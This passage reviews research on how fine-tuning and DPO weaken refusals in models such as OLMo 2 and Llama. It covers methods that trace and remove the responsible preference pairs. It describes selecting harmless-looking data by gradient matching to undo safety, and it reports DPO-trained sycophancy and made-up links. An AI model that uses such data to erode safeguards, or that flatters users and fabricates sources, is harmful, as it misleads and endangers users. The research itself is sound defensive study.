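The paper's claim that the loss of safety is inevitable holds only if the third requirement is met. The experiments did not measure this because calculating the curvature term required too much compute for the models tested. They also did not test whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time, but they did confirm that sensitivity was concentrated in relatively few directions.

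The team also fine-tuned two small chat models on several datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how harmful their answers to 520 harmful requests were. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full training | Llama-3.2-3B, full training | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
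| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by their gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on only a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen3-1.7B much less safe but had little effect on Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA, two of the harmless datasets barely changed Llama's score.

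The choice of data matters a great deal in Springer and colleagues' results, although they argue that better data curation cannot fix the problem. Both sets of 100 Alpaca examples were ordinary instructions, yet one raised Llama's score to 3.70 and the other to 1.76. The more damaging set was selected by gradient matching, which finds harmless-looking data whose gradients resemble those of harmful data. That result fits training that pushes the model directly towards unsafe behaviour at least as well as it fits a training path that gradually bends that way.

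They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights in sensitive directions. In full training, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones but missed the selected Alpaca examples. For LoRA, it did not reliably predict harmfulness. Because the score is calculated from the weights after training, it can't show whether curvature or the initial gradient caused the movement.

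*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the geometry differently. It reports that alignment makes the model's safety behaviour less sensitive to weight changes than in the baseline model, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sensitivity again in some later layers. According to this account, the model keeps its internal representation of safety, but the fine-tuning disrupts the later computation that turns it into a refusal.

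This would fit the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a model can still represent harm internally while it writes a harmful response. It would also mean that a model that stopped refusing after harmless fine-tuning may not need to relearn which requests are harmful. Retraining the later layers might be enough to restore its refusals.

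## Tracing unwanted behaviours to preference data and removing them

DPO can weaken a model's refusals, as fine-tuning on unrelated data can, and it did so in the OLMo 2 models. When preference training is the cause, developers can search the preference data for the pairs responsible, and outsiders can too if the data is public.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 to its preference data. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests, with or without an added instruction about format, such as a word limit. After DPO, it complied when the instruction was included and refused otherwise. They measured this on 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with 100 responses to each prompt and GPT-5-mini as the judge. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter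 model. Most tests of data tracing use datasets that researchers have deliberately corrupted, but nobody planted this behaviour.

### Matching pairs to a change in behaviour

The method compares the change in the model's behaviour with the difference between the two responses in each preference pair. It represents both as vectors of activations, the numbers a layer of the network calculates as it processes text. It takes all the activations from one layer of the SFT model and averages them over each response.

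1. For a prompt where the two versions of the model behave differently, subtract the activations for the SFT model's response from those for the DPO model's response. Averaging the results over 150 such prompts gives the behaviour vector, which serves as the probe.
2. For each preference pair, subtract the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the behaviour vector.

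Suppose activations had only two entries, one for complying with a harmful request and one for length, and the behaviour vector was (4, 1). A pair whose chosen response complies and whose rejected response refuses might have the vector (3, 0) and a similarity of 0.97. With the labels reversed, the similarity would be −0.97. A pair that differs only in length, with the vector (0, 2), would score 0.24.

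To check that the behaviour vector caused the behaviour and didn't just correlate with it, Xiao and Aranguri added the vector to the SFT model's activations as the model responded. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction.

The highest-ranked pairs contained harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. In these pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. These labels may result from how Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, built the dataset. For each prompt, Ai2 collected answers from several models in a pool of 20, used GPT-4o to grade them against a rubric, and made the highest-graded answer the chosen response. If GPT-4o gave credit for following detailed instructions, a harmful answer could outscore a refusal.

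At the other end of the ranking, the chosen response refused the request and the rejected one complied. Some of these requests were fairly harmless, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's programme. The vector therefore seems to measure compliance versus refusal more than harm.

### Removing or relabelling the pairs

High similarity doesn't prove that a pair caused the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri edited the dataset of 378,000 pairs and reran DPO from the SFT model.

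| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more unnecessary refusals |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more unnecessary refusals, small drop on GSM8K |
| Remove four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

The last row removes far more data, because it drops every pair in which either response came from one of the four models. If the dataset used all 20 models equally, that would be about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row. The 84% is also the best of four attempts, since each of four ranking methods picked a different set of models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors separately and kept the highest similarity.

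The team compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. A gradient method called LESS ranked pairs by how closely their DPO gradients resembled those of pairs that reward the unwanted behaviour. Both alternatives worked better than the probe when the team removed 3,000 pairs, but the probe worked best when they removed 30,000.

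| Ranking method | Cost for the full dataset |
|---|---|
| Probe | About $30 (12 GPU-hours) |
| Gradient method | About $320 (128 GPU-hours) |
| LLM judge | About $500 |

The cost given for the probe does not include building it. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each request from each version of the model, both with and without a formatting instruction, which left GPT-5-mini with 3.2 million responses to score. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the judge needed none of this preparation. The probe is therefore cheap mainly for someone who has already identified the behaviour.

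There is also a theoretical reason to expect a simple comparison of vectors to work. The usual tool for tracing behaviour to data is the influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how the model would change if a training example had more or less weight. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on a direction inside the model instead of on individual test responses, and shows that simple probe scores are a first-order approximation to the result. On a real post-training dataset, the probes were competitive at filtering for safety and 20 times faster.

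### When pairs push both ways

Xiao and Aranguri also grouped randomly sampled pairs by how closely they matched changes in the model's responses to ordinary user prompts. Two of the groups involved harmful requests, and the chosen responses complied in one group and refused in the other. The model still became more compliant, so the pairs favouring compliance must somehow have outweighed those favouring refusal.

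The ranking cannot explain why one side wins. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026), a study of how training changes the values that models express, points out that every behaviour has a highest-ranked and a lowest-ranked preference pair, whichever side wins.

One possible explanation is that the average decides. If *dᵢ* is the vector for pair *i* and *v* is the behaviour vector, the first DPO update might push the model towards the behaviour in proportion to

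$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\cdot v \;=\; N\,(\bar d\cdot v)$$

where *d̄* is the average over all *N* pairs. This resembles the priority level, which also depends on the dot product of an average vector with a behaviour's own. If 30,000 pairs each contributed +0.5 and 25,000 each contributed −0.5, the sum would be +2,500, and compliance would win despite the opposing pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri did not test this interpretation, and their results are compatible with it but don't establish it. Swapping a pair's labels changes the sum by twice as much as removing the pair, and swapping reduced the behaviour by 78%, compared with 63% for removal. That is far from double, but the reduction need not be proportional to the change in the sum, because the rate of the behaviour cannot fall below zero.

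*Where do LLM values come from* tested more directly whether averaged vectors can predict changes in 265 values. The researchers ranked the values by how far a dataset's average difference vector pointed towards each one, then compared this ranking with the changes they measured after training. The correlations were mostly positive, and using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. However, many of the values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, so some of this success may come from predicting that one trait.

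Two other results support using the average as a rough guide. Training OLMo 3 7B on only the half of HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs that pointed towards less safety made it even less safe than training on all the pairs. Likewise, training on the safer half of an SFT dataset made the model safer than training on the full dataset.

But the average vector failed to predict the effect of training on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. It pointed towards safety because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, yet DPO made the model less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen responses were far less safe than what the model would have written itself. They also trained on 16,000 pairs from OLMo 3's own preference data, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The two average vectors are equal and opposite, but the reversed labels, which favoured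 safety, produced larger changes.

A single average would also predict that OLMo 2 complies more with harmful requests in general, but the model complied only when they came with a formatting instruction. A better account would give more weight to pairs whose prompts resemble the prompt being answered, as Im and Li's equation for a single pair's margin does. Pairs that favour compliance might outweigh pairs that favour refusal among prompts with detailed instructions, even if the opposite is true for other prompts.

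### Describing a dataset in readable features

The probe can trace a behaviour only after someone has noticed it. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the data instead and produce a short list of features that annotators seem to reward.

The method uses a general-purpose embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a list of numbers, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites such lists as combinations of a few recurring features, learns 32 features for the dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, and a check tests whether the description predicts where the feature appears. A regression then estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length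 constant.

The first steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair take the same political stance, the labels can't reveal a preference between stances. The regression shows which preferences the labels express. The table gives examples from the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
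| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Annotators for Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF thus had opposite preferences about refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may get a result that neither group would want. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF could make a model less honest by teaching it to sound confident when it doesn't know the answer. Someone still has to read the examples to interpret a preference like the one in the last row. The annotators seem to have rejected sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the prompts, rather than for political reasons, since most of them leaned to the centre or left.

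On average, the 32 features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting preferences. The analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to repair the Chatbot Arena data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) and did not change significantly on the other parts. They did not train a chat model with these rewards. The covariance rule suggests that such a model would refuse more, though how much more depends on the responses it already gives.

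### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, combine the two approaches. Like Movva and colleagues, they look for readable features, but they take them from the activations of the model they are about to train. They then train the model to check their predictions.

Researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations and grouped features that tend to occur together. They then applied the SAE to Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3, and looked for groups of features that appear more in chosen responses than in rejected ones. One version of the analysis does this for pairs about similar subjects. Another compares the chosen and rejected responses to a particular kind of prompt. This comparison can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous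 requests from one that rewards refusing requests for ordinary advice.

After DPO, the team compared the SFT and DPO models' responses to prompts from Dolci. The first version's predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). The prompt-specific predictions explained 58%, probably because many kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. These are strong results for predictions made before training, but they are weak evidence of how the model would behave in new situations because the prompts came from the same dataset.

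The analysis in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* correctly predicted that DPO on Dolci would make the model more compliant with harmful requests. It also found behaviours that hardly anyone would think to test for. One group of preference pairs rewards stories in which characters relaxing in a pond break wind and the smell kills nearby fish. Another rewards praising users who ask nonsensical physics questions. Broad tests of sycophancy showed almost no change after DPO, so they would have missed this behaviour. In a third group, the prompts ask for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model answered such prompts with more links, nearly all of them made up.

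### Changing what the model learns from the same data

Developers who find an unwanted feature can remove the pairs that contain it, but Bhalla and colleagues also tested methods that keep the pairs. The most successful, reward shaping, subtracts a score *s* for the unwanted behaviour from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

This has the same form as the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed for sycophancy. Replacing the margin *m* in the DPO loss with *m* + λ(*s_w* − *s_l*), where *s_w* and *s_l* are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, has the same effect. The score then accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less left to learn. Suppose λ is 1 and complying with a harmful request scores 2 points more than refusing. At the start of training, a pair that favours compliance then has a weight of 0.12 and a pair that favours refusal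 has a weight of 0.88, instead of ½ each.

Bhalla and colleagues tried this on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, where ordinary DPO had reduced refusals of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased those refusals without also increasing refusals of harmless requests, and it kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. Prompting the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, so that it would not learn to show it unprompted, did not consistently help.

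A different approach, activation steering, adds a vector to the model's activations during training. When the team used it to strengthen refusals in the chosen responses, the model adapted to the intervention and the refusal vector lost some of its effect. Steering the rejected responses towards refusal worked better, because it reduced the pressure on the model to learn that refusals are dispreferred.

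All these methods work best when the unwanted behaviour is separate from everything else. In tests on five kinds of formatting, including bold text, tables and emojis, reducing one often reduced the others too. The SAE features were more selective than other detectors but had a weaker effect overall.

The behaviours tied to particular prompts were even harder to reduce. The best intervention lowered the average rate of each of the four the team targeted, but only the fall in made-up links was statistically significant. Removing the strange fan fiction from the preference data did not stop DPO from encouraging it. The team found many more examples of it in the SFT data and suggests that DPO on related pairs strengthened what SFT had already taught.

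### When filtering doesn't help

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), found the same difficulty with a wider range of behaviours. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 SFT examples, ranked the examples with probes, activation vectors, gradients and an LLM judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say this less often.

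The ranking methods did work in a test where half the data was risky financial advice that made the model broadly misaligned. Removing the examples the judge ranked highest cut the rate of misaligned responses from 18.7% to zero, and removing those the probe ranked highest cut it to 2.7%. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other behaviours already belonged to a general assistant persona, which almost any SFT data could bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them.

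Refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by filtering. They studied SFT with a small set of added weights, so their findings may not carry over to DPO. Still, the compliance that Xiao and Aranguri reduced by 63% in OLMo 2 was also a change in refusals, so their result is weak evidence that filtering preference pairs would work equally well for sycophancy or overconfidence.

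### What each method can catch

| Method | Known behaviours | Unknown behaviours | Interactions between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (Xiao and Aranguri) | Traces them to pairs after training | Some, by grouping pairs | Scores each pair separately |
| Readable features (Movva and colleagues) | Only if one of the features matches | Common ones, before training | Shows conflicts between datasets, not their outcome |
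| Model's own features (Bhalla and colleagues) | Predicts them and traces them to groups of pairs | Common and some rare ones, before training | Predicts totals, but not why they arise |

All of these methods need the preference data, and the probe also needs checkpoints from before and after DPO. Ai2 (2026) publishes both for its OLMo models, which allowed an outside company to do this work. Only the developer could apply these methods to a model whose training data is private.

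Interactions between pairs are the hardest to catch, because a pair can look harmless and still contribute to a harmful change. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, DPO on pairs that mostly contained two refusals made models refuse far less often. The difference between two refusals barely points towards compliance, so the probe would probably rank such a pair near the middle. Filtering by CHES score would flag the pair, but the score doesn't show which behaviour will gain the lost probability.

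Retraining without a group of pairs measures that group's full effect, including its interactions with the rest of the data. However, the number of possible groups grows quickly. There are 4,845 ways to leave out four of the 20 source models in the OLMo 2 data, and each would need its own DPO run.
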